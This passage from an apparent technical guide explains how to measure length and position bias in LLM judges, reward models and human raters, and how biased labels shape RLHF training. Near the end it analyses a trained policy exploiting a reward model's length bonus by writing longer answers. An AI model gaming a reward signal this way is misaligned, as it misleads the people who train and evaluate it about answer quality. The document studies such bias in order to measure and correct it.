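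Suppose extra length adds $\tau$ to an answer's score, and the side changes from a rewrite, such as corrected spelling, add $\epsilon$. Then $y^{+}$ scores $\tau + \epsilon$ more than the original, and the single-rewrite estimate includes both amounts. The twice-rewritten answer $y^{+-}$ has lost the extra length but still has the corrected spelling, so it scores about $\epsilon$ more than the original. Subtracting its score from that of $y^{+}$ leaves $\tau$.

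In one of the paper's examples, a sloppily typed answer about video games scored 0.117, a longer rewrite scored 0.155, and that rewrite shortened again scored 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.038 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.007, so most of the apparent benefit of length came from tidying the text. Across eight randomly chosen examples that the paper prints from the same dataset, the average estimate is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference is large enough to show that the side changes matter.

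The proof that the side changes cancel assumes that these changes have the same distribution in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the effects of length and content without interacting with them. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since lengthening can add facts and shortening can remove them.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a sentiment classifier, treating its output as a reward. The classifier should respond to how positive a film review is and hardly at all to its length. They selected reviews so that the share of long ones rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate of length's effect rose as the correlation between length and sentiment increased. The single-rewrite estimate became slightly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

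On real reward models, the naive estimate of the length effect was much larger than the double-rewrite estimate. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce length bias improved less than the naive estimates suggested. These findings are a good reason to distrust raw correlations, but they don't show that length bias is negligible in every reward model. Fein and colleagues measured large drops with a single rewrite, and these are hard to attribute entirely to the other changes that rewriting introduces.

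### Comparing the model's choices with people's

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to produce a shorter and a longer version of an answer to each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the versions, and three people also compared each pair.

For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the longer version and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the majority of the three people prefer it and 0 otherwise. The paper defines two measures over $N$ pairs:

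$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is the share of pairs on which the model prefers the longer version, and miscalibration is the share on which it disagrees with people. The researchers report a skew of 60.1% for length. For a single model tested on 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a skew of this size is only weak evidence of a preference for length. It also has to be compared with how often people prefer the longer version, because they may prefer it in some pairs. Length and vagueness were the two features on which the LLM judges differed most from people.

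Miscalibration can be high even when a model favors longer versions no more than people do. If a model and the human majority each preferred the longer version on 60% of pairs, but their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of pairs. The model's skew minus the human skew is a better measure of length bias relative to people. Miscalibration can't be smaller than the size of this difference.

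Ties can also inflate miscalibration. People could declare a tie, but the definition of $h_i$ counts a tie as a preference for the shorter version. A reward model that chose the longer version would therefore count as disagreeing with people who saw no difference.

### The length-exchange test

A length-exchange test measures how strongly length sways a pairwise judge, without using quality labels. It combines double rewriting, the swap test's practice of querying the judge in both slot orders, and a log-odds estimate based on counting flips. These parts are published, but the combined test isn't an established method.

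The team draws 200 of its 400 pairs at random. For each answer, an LLM other than the judge writes a longer version and then shortens that version. If the original was already long, the LLM shortens it first and then lengthens the result. The team discards the originals, so both versions of every answer are rewrites. The long version should be about twice as long as the short one for both X and Y. Before seeing any verdicts, the team removes rewrites that add or drop a claim.

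The judge then answers four queries about each pair:

| Query | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, long | Y, short |
| 2 | X, short | Y, long |
| 3 | Y, short | X, long |
| 4 | Y, long | X, short |

Queries 1 and 2 swap the lengths but keep X in the first slot. Queries 3 and 4 do the same with Y in the first slot. In each pair, either the same content wins twice, the longer answer wins twice, or the shorter answer wins twice.

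Suppose queries 1 and 2 give these results, with no ties:

| Result | Pairs | Verdicts for the longer answer | Verdicts for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content wins twice | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Longer answer wins twice | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Shorter answer wins twice | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 240 | 160 |

Exchanging the lengths of the two answers changed the winner in 60 of 200 pairs (30%). When the judge compared the original answers again, only 6% of its verdicts changed. The longer answer won 60% of the verdicts. Each answer was the longer one in exactly half of the queries, so the 10 points above 50% can't come from longer answers having better content to begin with.

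To estimate the length pull, let $d$ be the quality gap in favour of X at equal lengths, $b$ the slot pull and $\lambda$ the length pull. X wins query 1 with probability $\sigma(d+b+\lambda)$ and query 2 with probability $\sigma(d+b-\lambda)$. If the two verdicts are independent,

$$\frac{P(\text{longer twice})}{P(\text{shorter twice})} = \frac{\sigma(d+b+\lambda)\,\sigma(\lambda-d-b)}{\sigma(-d-b-\lambda)\,\sigma(d+b-\lambda)} = e^{2\lambda}.$$

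The quality gap and the slot pull both cancel. With 50 pairs going to the longer answer twice and 10 to the shorter, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{50}{10} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 5 \approx 0.80.$$

Its standard error is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1/50 + 1/10} = 0.17$, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 1.14. If two answers are equally good, the longer one has a 69% chance of winning. If the judge would prefer answer X 80% of the time at equal lengths, X wins 90% of the time when it is longer and 64% when it is shorter.

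The estimate is larger than the judge's slot pull of 0.55, although the intervals overlap. It applies only to the doubling of length that the team created, and a smaller difference would probably have less effect. Like the slot pull, the estimate is an average that may hide large differences between pairs.

The team still needs queries 3 and 4, even though the slot pull cancels from the formula. A judge that always picked the first slot would choose X in queries 1 and 2, so it would seem to judge by content alone. Queries 3 and 4 would reveal its position bias, because it would choose Y in both. Comparing query 1 with query 3, and query 2 with query 4, also gives the team a swap test on the rewritten answers.

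Suppose the second set of queries gives the same totals, though the results differ on some pairs. The combined estimate is still 0.80, and its interval is somewhat narrower. The two sets aren't independent, so the team should calculate the combined interval by resampling whole prompts.

The team shouldn't discard verdicts that change with slot order before applying the formula. A response that wins in both orders has passed two noisy comparisons, which doubles the log-odds in its favour, so the formula would give a pull of 1.6 for a judge whose true pull was 0.8.

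### Length exchange with a scalar reward model

For a scalar reward model, the team scores the four versions separately and doesn't need to vary the slot order. Suppose X scores 1.9 when long and 0.9 when short, and Y scores 1.3 when long and 0.7 when short. The long X scores 1.2 higher than the short Y, and the long Y scores 0.4 higher than the short X, so the longer answer wins both times.

The scores contain more information than the winners alone. Extra length adds 1.0 to the score of X and 0.6 to the score of Y, and the average, 0.8, is the length pull for this pair. The team can average this figure over all pairs. The flip-count formula is unsuitable here because it assumes random variation that a scalar reward model's scores normally lack.

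In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference in scores is a difference in log-odds, so a length effect of 0.8 means the same as it does for the judge. But reward models use very different scales. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between good and bad answers of 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A length effect of 0.8 would be small for the first model and considerable for the second, so the team should report the effect relative to the spread of the scores, as Reber and colleagues do.

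### When a rewrite changes the content

The main weakness of the length-exchange test is that a longer version may also be a better or worse answer. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the original sentence states that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version also recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day and mentions jogging and cycling. A judge might prefer it for the added advice rather than the length, but the test would count that preference as length bias.

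Double rewriting doesn't solve this problem, because the LLM can drop the added advice when it shortens the answer. Only the long version then contains the advice, so the estimate still includes the effect of that advice.

Comparing the claims in each version catches the clearest cases, but it requires a person or a model other than the judge. Reber and colleagues recommend reading sample rewrites and revising the instructions, because rewriters can fail in unexpected ways. Their rewriter sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it.

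The team can also repeat the test with long versions that only restate what the short ones say. If the judge's preference for the long versions is about as strong as before, added content probably isn't the cause. If the preference falls from 0.80 to nearly zero, the judge was probably rewarding the extra detail, and the team has to find out whether people want that detail too.

### Near-zero correlations and large padding effects

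The findings of two recent audits seem to conflict on whether length bias still matters. In June 2026, *Reliability without Validity* reported correlations between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In July, Yang and colleagues reported padding effects of about 13% to 55%. The choice of judges can't fully explain the difference, because both studies included MiniMax M2.7. Its correlation was 0.0004 in the first study, while the padding effect for the MiniMax models was about 13% in the second.

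The studies measured different things. The correlation describes how verdicts vary with length across ordinary chat answers, and it also depends on whether the longer answers are better. The padding test adds filler to one answer, in a benchmark built to mislead judges. If the padding figure is the share of verdicts that changed, it counts changes in both directions, so a judge that often penalised filler could show a large effect without preferring longer answers.

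Random variation may also explain much of the 13%, since two runs of MiniMax M2.7 would disagree on about 11% of MT-Bench pairs. The rate on LLMBar could differ, and Yang and colleagues don't report it. Random variation alone can change at most 50% of verdicts, so it can't be the only cause for Qwen3-1.7B if 54.7% of its verdicts changed.

The near-zero correlations need checking as well. If longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, an accurate judge should show a positive correlation even without length bias. The reported correlations are also smaller than chance would normally produce. With 2,391 comparisons, the typical sampling error of a correlation is about 0.02, but the largest of the 21 correlations is 0.0103. The judges saw the same answers, so the correlations aren't independent, but it is still surprising that all 21 are so close to zero.

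A mistake in aligning lengths with verdicts could hide length bias. Suppose X is 200 words longer than Y and the judge picks X in both orders. With X first, the length difference (first answer minus second) is +200 and the verdict is +1. With Y first, they should be −200 and −1. If a script reverses the verdict but leaves the length difference at +200, the two observations cancel, and the correlation would be zero even for a judge that always picked the longer answer.

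Only the flipped pairs would still contribute to the correlation. For a judge with the audit's median flip rate of 9%, the remaining correlation would typically be about 0.006, close to the reported figures. This is an inference from the size of the numbers, which the individual verdicts would confirm or refute once the researchers release them, as they plan to. Until then, the correlations only weakly support the paper's recommendation to give verbosity bias less prominence when validating judges.

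A team can test its script by replacing the judge's verdicts with those of an artificial judge that always picks the longer answer. The correlation between length and verdict should then be strongly positive. If it is close to zero, the script has misaligned the lengths and the verdicts.

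## Testing human annotators

Like LLM judges, human annotators can favor a response because of its position or length, and their labels are often the standard for testing those judges. A team has to audit annotators differently from LLM judges because people remember what they have read.

### Why people need a different swap test

An LLM judge has no memory between conversations, so the team can test it on the same two answers in both orders within a minute. A human rater who sees the pair again may recognize it and repeat the earlier choice.

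Suppose raters with no memory of their earlier choices would change their verdict on 20% of pairs when the order is swapped and on 6% when it stays the same, like the LLM judge in the running example. If raters instead recognize half of the pairs and always repeat their earlier choice on those, the team will measure 10% and 3%, and the order effect will appear to be 7 points instead of 14.

In the simplest test for position bias, each rater sees a pair only once, and software picks the order at random for each rater and each pair. Neither position then gets better answers on average, so the verdicts can be used to estimate raters' net preference for one position. This works even if every pair has only one rater. It is the only practical design for data like Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a set of 128,287 comparisons from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). This is because voters there judge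 replies to prompts they wrote themselves, and prompts almost never recur across pairs.

If several raters judge each pair, the team can show each order to half of them. With four raters, two see X first and two see Y first. Choosing the order at random for each rater would produce that even split on only 37.5% of pairs, and all four raters would see the same order on 12.5%. The team should vary which raters see which order from pair to pair, so that a difference between two groups of raters doesn't look like an order effect.

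This design also measures order sensitivity that has no overall direction. The formula for the repeat test still holds, with disagreement between raters replacing changes on repeat. The disagreement rate between raters who see different orders therefore exceeds the rate between raters who see the same order by the square of the change in X's share of the verdicts when the order is swapped.

For example, raters might disagree on 27% of pairs when they see the responses in the same order and on 30% when they see them in opposite orders. The extra 3 points would mean that order typically changes X's share of the verdicts by about 17 points (0.17² ≈ 0.03). With 400 pairs and four raters each, the margin of error is also roughly 3 points, so an effect of this size would be hard to detect.

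Neither design shows how often an individual rater would flip. To measure this, the team can send a small sample of pairs back to the same raters after a delay, half in reverse order and half in the original order. Memory may still lower both flip rates, but the pairs kept in the original order show how often raters change their minds without a swap. With 100 pairs in each half, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of 8 points, so the test can detect only large effects.

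| Design | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order for each rater | Net slot preference | No flip rate |
| Half the raters in each order | Net slot preference and the effect of order on individual pairs | Needs at least four raters per pair to separate order from disagreement |
| Delayed repeats of a small sample | Each rater's flip rate and repeat rate | Memory can lower both rates |

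### What to record

For every verdict, the team should log which answer was in which slot, who the rater was, when the rater started and finished, and how long each answer was. Without the slots, it can't calculate position bias. The rater's identity matters because a net slot preference of 5 points could mean that everyone leans slightly towards the first slot, or that one rater in ten always picks it.

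Timing data show whether raters had enough time to read the answers and whether their choices changed during a long session. In *JudgmentBench*, practicing attorneys took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two legal documents and 4.7 minutes to score one against a rubric. *JudgmentBench* suggests that comparing may be faster partly because raters take shortcuts, such as favoring the longer document.

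*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes testing whether stress shifts raters' preferences. It notes that public datasets do not reliably include rater IDs and often lack detailed records of task assignments.

### The second response in HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) presents a preference dataset from NVIDIA in which the second response won more often than the first. For each prompt, three to five annotators rated each of two responses on its own, then said which was better and by how much. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result, which could give an overall score of zero when annotators disagreed.

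Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, so Response 2 won about 53% of the tasks that had a winner. The final dataset contains 7,118 tasks with a winner. For that many tasks, a sign test puts the result about 5.5 standard deviations from an even split, far too large a difference to be chance.

The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or that annotators may have favored the response they read later. Most of the gap comes from slight preferences (18.5% for Response 2 and 14.8% for Response 1). Position bias could produce this pattern, because annotators who saw little difference still had to choose. Slightly better responses in the second slot could also produce it.

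The separate helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with Response 2 rated higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. But the annotators saw both responses when they gave these ratings, so order could have influenced the ratings too, and the gap doesn't confirm the first explanation.

Showing half of the annotators each order would have separated the explanations without adding any ratings. If only one explanation were true, Response 2's share of decided tasks would be:

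| Explanation | Response 2 shown second | Response 2 shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models wrote Response 2 more often | 53% | 53% |
| Annotators favored the second slot | 53% | 47% |

A mixture of position bias and a preference for one response's content would fall in between. If Response 2 won 53% of the time when shown second and 51% when shown first, its average would be 52%. Its content would then account for the 2 points above 50%, and its position would add or subtract 1 point. Randomizing which response went first would also have worked, because any remaining advantage for the second position would then have been position bias. With one verdict per task, about 1,800 decided tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size.

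Wang and colleagues consider the 5.1-point gap small compared with the position bias of 25% to 75% that Zheng and colleagues found in LLM judges. But the gap is a net figure, so even if position bias caused all of it, the gap would only give a minimum for the share of labels that depend on order.

### Crowd workers who saw both orders

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a swap test on people. They recruited 75 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into 25 groups of three. Each group judged answers to a single question. Every worker judged 15 pairs of answers, each in both orders, which produced 2,250 verdicts. For each pair, workers chose the answer they found more coherent and closer to a reference answer.

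On average, workers picked the same slot in both orders on 20% of pairs, but the researchers report this figure only for the slot where it was larger. The total flip rate could be anywhere from 20%, if no flips favored the other slot, to 40%, if flips were equally common in both directions. A worker who clicked at random would pick the first slot twice on 25% of pairs and the second slot twice on another 25%.

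The experiment can't separate position bias from careless or uncertain choices, because no worker saw a pair twice in the same order. Memory could also have made the workers look more consistent, since both versions of each pair were in the same set of 30.

Koo and colleagues conclude that people are less biased than LLM judges on average. For position bias, they compare the workers' rate of 20% with 32% for Vicuna-13B, an early open model. However, GPT-4 picked the first slot twice on 17% of pairs and the second slot twice on 6%, and both rates are below the workers' 20%.

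The researchers also measured length preference from the workers' verdicts. They calculated how often workers preferred the longer answer and how often the shorter one, then reported the larger share, 52%. This leaves the direction of the preference uncertain, although by the paper's convention for LLM judges, a figure above 50% means a preference for longer answers. The margin of error would be about 2 points if the 2,250 verdicts were independent, but it is wider because the same workers gave repeated verdicts. The result is little evidence of a length preference, and the experiment didn't hold answer quality constant.

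### No common direction

Position preferences vary between groups of raters. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, found no significant position preference among its human annotators, but GPT-4o generally preferred the later response on the same kind of task.

Arena users favored the opposite position from the annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference. In March 2026, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In May, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that these votes favored the model on the left, and that Arena had added a term to its ranking model to correct for it. The entry doesn't give the size of the bias. A team that hires raters should measure their position bias, because its direction differs across these results.

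### Do people prefer longer answers of equal quality?

The best recent evidence comes from a follow-up experiment in *JudgmentBench*. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better documents were almost always longer. To separate length from quality, they kept each "excellent" document and generated a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the original had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000.

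Twelve of the original attorneys judged 300 of these new pairs. They had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the original comparisons, but in only 43.7% after the change. The drop of 26.7 points has a 95% interval of 11 to 41 points.

The paper uses a simple model to divide the original preference into a length component $L$ and a remaining component $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

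Half of the drop gives $L$ = 13.3 points, and the average of the two win rates minus 50% gives $Q$ = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage above chance, with an interval of 44% to 94%. At equal length, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time.

This is strong evidence that length, or something that comes with it, influenced the attorneys. A document three times as long may contain more useful analysis, so they may not have preferred length for its own sake. The attorneys had also judged the original pairs, so some may have recognized the excellent document and repeated their earlier choice, which would have made the drop smaller.

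The preference for length may not increase steadily with the difference in length. In the original comparisons, attorneys preferred the better document 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Annotators in *Cheems* tended to prefer the longer response when the difference was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large. A single coefficient for length would not show that reversal, so an audit should also report results by size of difference.

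In ordinary preference data, the relationship between length and preference is weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were consistently but only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone couldn't reliably identify the chosen response. This comparison doesn't control for quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length.

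### The style adjustment on Arena

Arena has enough votes to estimate the effect of length by regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, which adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model behind the leaderboard. With length as the only style feature, the probability $p$ that model A beats model B follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z, \qquad z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}\right),$$

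where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\ell$ is the length of its answer in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Dividing by the total length makes the measure proportional. Before normalization, answers of 600 and 300 tokens have a difference of one third, and so do answers of 60 and 30.

The full version also includes the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Its coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization sets the standard deviation to 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists therefore reflected the length of the answers containing them.

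After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

These changes don't measure how biased voters are. The strength $\beta$ represents a model's average quality, but its answers can be better on some prompts than others. If its longer answers tend to be better, $\gamma$ includes some of the value of that higher quality. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Adjusting for length would then penalize a model for giving useful explanations.

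The estimate may not apply to other tasks either. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently and made the unadjusted ranking the default for search. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes Scale AI's ranking of models by human votes, which controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Longer answers can take longer to appear, so without this control, voters' impatience could hide some of their preference for length.

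### Why agreement with people can hide length bias

Teams often validate an LLM judge by checking how often it agrees with people. If those people have a length bias, this check can favor a judge that shares it. Suppose a team compares the two judges from the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with human raters who are as accurate as the biased judge (90% when the longer answer is better and 60% when the shorter one is), and that everyone's errors are otherwise independent.

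| | Picks the better answer | Picks the longer answer | Agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 78% | 70% | – |
| Judge without length bias | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| Judge with length bias | 78% | 70% | 70% |

The biased judge agrees with people more often than the unbiased judge does, although it is less accurate. If the team subtracts the rate at which people choose the longer answer from each judge's rate, the biased judge scores zero and the unbiased judge appears to favor shorter answers by 14 points.

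Collecting more human labels per comparison won't remove length bias. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% when the shorter one is. A majority vote of three independent raters would be right 97% and 65% of the time, so the gap would grow slightly, from 30 to 32 points.

The team can audit the human labels with the length-exchange test, but it should assign the four versions of each pair to different raters, because a person who has read the long version of an answer would probably recognize the short one. If people pick the longer version 56% of the time and the judge picks it 60% of the time, both share a preference for length of 6 points above 50%, and the judge's preference is 4 points stronger.

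The shared preference for longer answers is acceptable if users want the extra detail, but not if raters choose longer answers to save time. If the team recorded how long raters took, comparing rushed and careful verdicts can help distinguish these cases. For tasks with checkable answers, the team can use correctness as the standard instead, as Fein and colleagues did in mathematics.

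## What biased labels do to a trained model

Labellers normally judge each pair of answers only once, so the training data don't show which labels would have changed if the order had been reversed. The harm these labels do depends on how the team decides which answer goes first.

### Random order turns flips into coin tosses

Suppose software picks the order of each pair at random and, for simplicity, the judge would repeat its audit verdicts exactly. The order doesn't affect the label on the 320 pairs where the judge chose the same winner twice. On the other 80, the order decides the winner, so a fifth of all the labels are random and carry no information about the answers. The judge's lean towards the first slot doesn't matter here, because each answer is equally likely to be in either slot.

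Let $q$ be the probability that the label would favour answer X if order had no effect, and let $f$ be the flip rate. If flips are equally common on all kinds of pairs, then with random order

$$P(\text{label favours X}) = (1-f)\,q + \frac{f}{2}.$$

The preference margin is the probability that X wins minus the probability that it loses. If X wins with probability $q$ under unbiased labels, a flip rate of $f$ shrinks the margin from $2q - 1$ to $(1-f)(2q-1)$, so a 20% flip rate removes a fifth of it. For example, if a new model's answers would beat an old model's 70% of the time, the measured win rate is 66%, and the margin falls from 40 points to 32. Detecting the smaller margin takes about 1.56 times as many labels (1/0.8²).

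In practice, label flips are more common on close pairs, whose margin is already small, so the average margin usually shrinks by less than a fifth. When two answers are equally good, a coin toss gives the right label on average.

A coin toss picks the wrong answer half the time, so a flip rate of 20% amounts to 10% wrong labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use the same equation for label noise, written in terms of the share of wrong labels, $\eta = f/2$. They show that a reward model trained in the usual way learns the noisy probabilities. With 10% wrong labels, an answer that should win 90% of the time wins 82%, and its reward advantage falls from 2.20 to 1.52. With enough labels, the better answer still gets the higher reward as long as fewer than half of them are wrong.

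Biased labels can do more damage when data is limited. Wang and colleagues warn that both reward models and DPO can overfit to wrong labels, because these labels often contradict the model's ranking and so get the most weight.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much wrong labels hurt a trained model, based on experiments with deliberately corrupted labels. Raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points lowered the model's win rate by less than 10 points, as long as the share stayed below 30%. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it did harm at 50%, where the labels were random.

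*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that preference accuracy, the share of pairs a trained model ranks correctly, fell from 63.6% to 55.2% when the researchers reversed 40% of the labels. The original labels contained some errors, so 63.6% isn't a noise-free baseline.

The judge in the running example would add about 10% wrong labels, within the range where losses were modest. Claude Haiku 4.5, which flipped on 79.5% of the news-summary pairs, would add about 40%. If the experiments corrupted easy and close pairs alike, these comparisons probably overstate the harm from position bias, because a wrong label on a close pair matters less.

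### A fixed order turns the bias into an advantage

Suppose the team compares a new model with an old one, and its script always puts the new model's answer first. If the two models are equally good, each wins 160 of the 320 consistent pairs, and the order determines which model wins the other 80.

| Order | Flipped pairs won by the new model | Flipped pairs won by the old model | New model's win rate |
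|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 40 | About 40 | About 50% |
| New model always first | 60 | 20 | 55% |
| New model always second | 20 | 60 | 45% |

The fixed order adds 5 points to the new model's win rate, equal to the judge's net slot preference. More data won't remove this advantage. With 400 comparisons, a 55% win rate is barely distinguishable from chance. With 40,000, the margin of error is half a point, so the same win rate would look like overwhelming evidence that the new model is better, even though it isn't.

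Which audit result matters more depends on how response order is assigned. With random order, the flip rate determines how many labels are uninformative. With a fixed order, the net slot preference determines how far the win rate moves, so a judge whose flips favored each slot equally would leave the win rate at 50% even if the new model always came first.

A fixed order does no systematic harm if it is unrelated to the answers' content. For example, a script might draw two answers from the same model under the same settings and show them in the order they arrived. But if the script puts the longer answer first, longer answers gain the 5 points. The judge's position bias then becomes a length bias in the training labels, even if the judge has no preference for length.

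The same mistake can spoil the evaluation of a judge. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a judge that reads two replies and gives a positive score if it prefers the first. The researchers originally tested it with the preferred reply always first. Its accuracy was 83.3% after one pass through the training data and 95.2% after two, then fell to 62.4% by the fifth.

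They later separated the effect of content from the effect of order. Let $s(c, r)$ be the score with the preferred reply $c$ first and the other reply $r$ second. The two parts are

$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(c,r) - s(r,c)], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(c,r) + s(r,c)].$$

The content part corresponds to the quality gap $d$ in the threshold model, and the order part corresponds to the slot pull $b$. The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. Accuracy rose and fell with the evaluator's pull towards the first reply, although the researchers had initially attributed the peak to their learning-rate schedule.

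*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an even larger order effect. Changing the order of the answers moved the accuracy of RRM-7B, a pairwise judge, between 75.8% and 29.6% on an instruction-following benchmark. If these figures come from the two opposite orders, the judge's average accuracy is about 53%. Labels collected in random order would then be barely better than chance, while a fixed order could make the judge look either competent or worse than chance.

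### Why length bias does not average out

The team can randomise the order in which answers appear, but this doesn't change their length. If a judge favours longer answers, its errors all lean that way, so collecting more labels only makes the reward model's estimate of that preference more precise.

The model being trained, called the policy, can't earn a higher reward by being shown first because it doesn't control its slot. It does control the length of its answer and the order of material inside it, and that order affects scalar reward models. Fein and colleagues found deviations of 2% to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared in a list.

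Suppose the learned reward is the sum of an answer's quality $q$ and a bonus $h$ that depends on its length:

$$\hat r(x,y) = q(x,y) + h(y).$$

The penalty for drifting from the reference model uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

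The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. With penalty strength $\beta$, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference model with each answer weighted by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty. For two equally good answers, the quality terms cancel, and the odds of the longer one rise by a factor of

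$$e^{(h_{\text{long}} - h_{\text{short}})/\beta}.$$

Suppose the difference in length is worth 0.3 reward units and the reference model writes each answer half the time.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Increase in the odds of the longer answer | Share of longer answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 65% |
| 0.1 | 20-fold | 95% |
| 0.05 | 403-fold | 99.8% |

The policy moves so far from the reference model because the extra reward outweighs the penalty for moving. With a bonus of 0.3 for the longer answer and no other reward, the reference model earns 0.15 on average. At a penalty strength of 0.1, writing the longer answer 95% of the time earns 0.286 and incurs a penalty of 0.050, which leaves 0.236. Always writing the longer answer leaves slightly less, 0.231, because the penalty grows by more than the reward.

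A difference of 0.3 doesn't require an extreme bias. In the length-exchange test, doubling an answer's length was worth 0.8 to the judge. If a reward model learned the same preference and the bonus grew with the logarithm of length, making an answer 30% longer would add 0.3. The penalty strengths in the table are also realistic. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used all three.

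### From a small shift in labels to the policy

The same formula applies to any systematic shift in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use it to trace how raters' stress might affect the labels and then the trained model. Suppose 20% of the labels come from raters under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer answers that offer immediate reassurance. Over all labels, the preference for such answers rises by 3 percentage points (0.20 × 0.15).

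For two answers that would otherwise be evenly matched, the probability of preferring the reassuring one rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fitted this exactly would give it an advantage of

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12.$$

Training would multiply the odds of the reassuring answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, which is about 3 at a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$ and 11 at $\beta = 0.05$.

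Hiring more raters wouldn't reduce the 3-point shift, and it might not make the shift much easier to measure, because raters who share working conditions may make similar judgments. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments in the same group. They provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

These numbers illustrate a hypothesis. The paper has no direct evidence that stress changes preference labels, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the size of the effect in real RLHF systems has yet to be measured. But the calculation is the same whatever causes the shift. When the new model always comes first in the running example, its win rate against an equally good model is 55%, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.20. At a penalty strength of 0.1, this advantage would raise the odds of the new model's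 style of answer about sevenfold, if the reward model could recognise that style.

### What the formula leaves out

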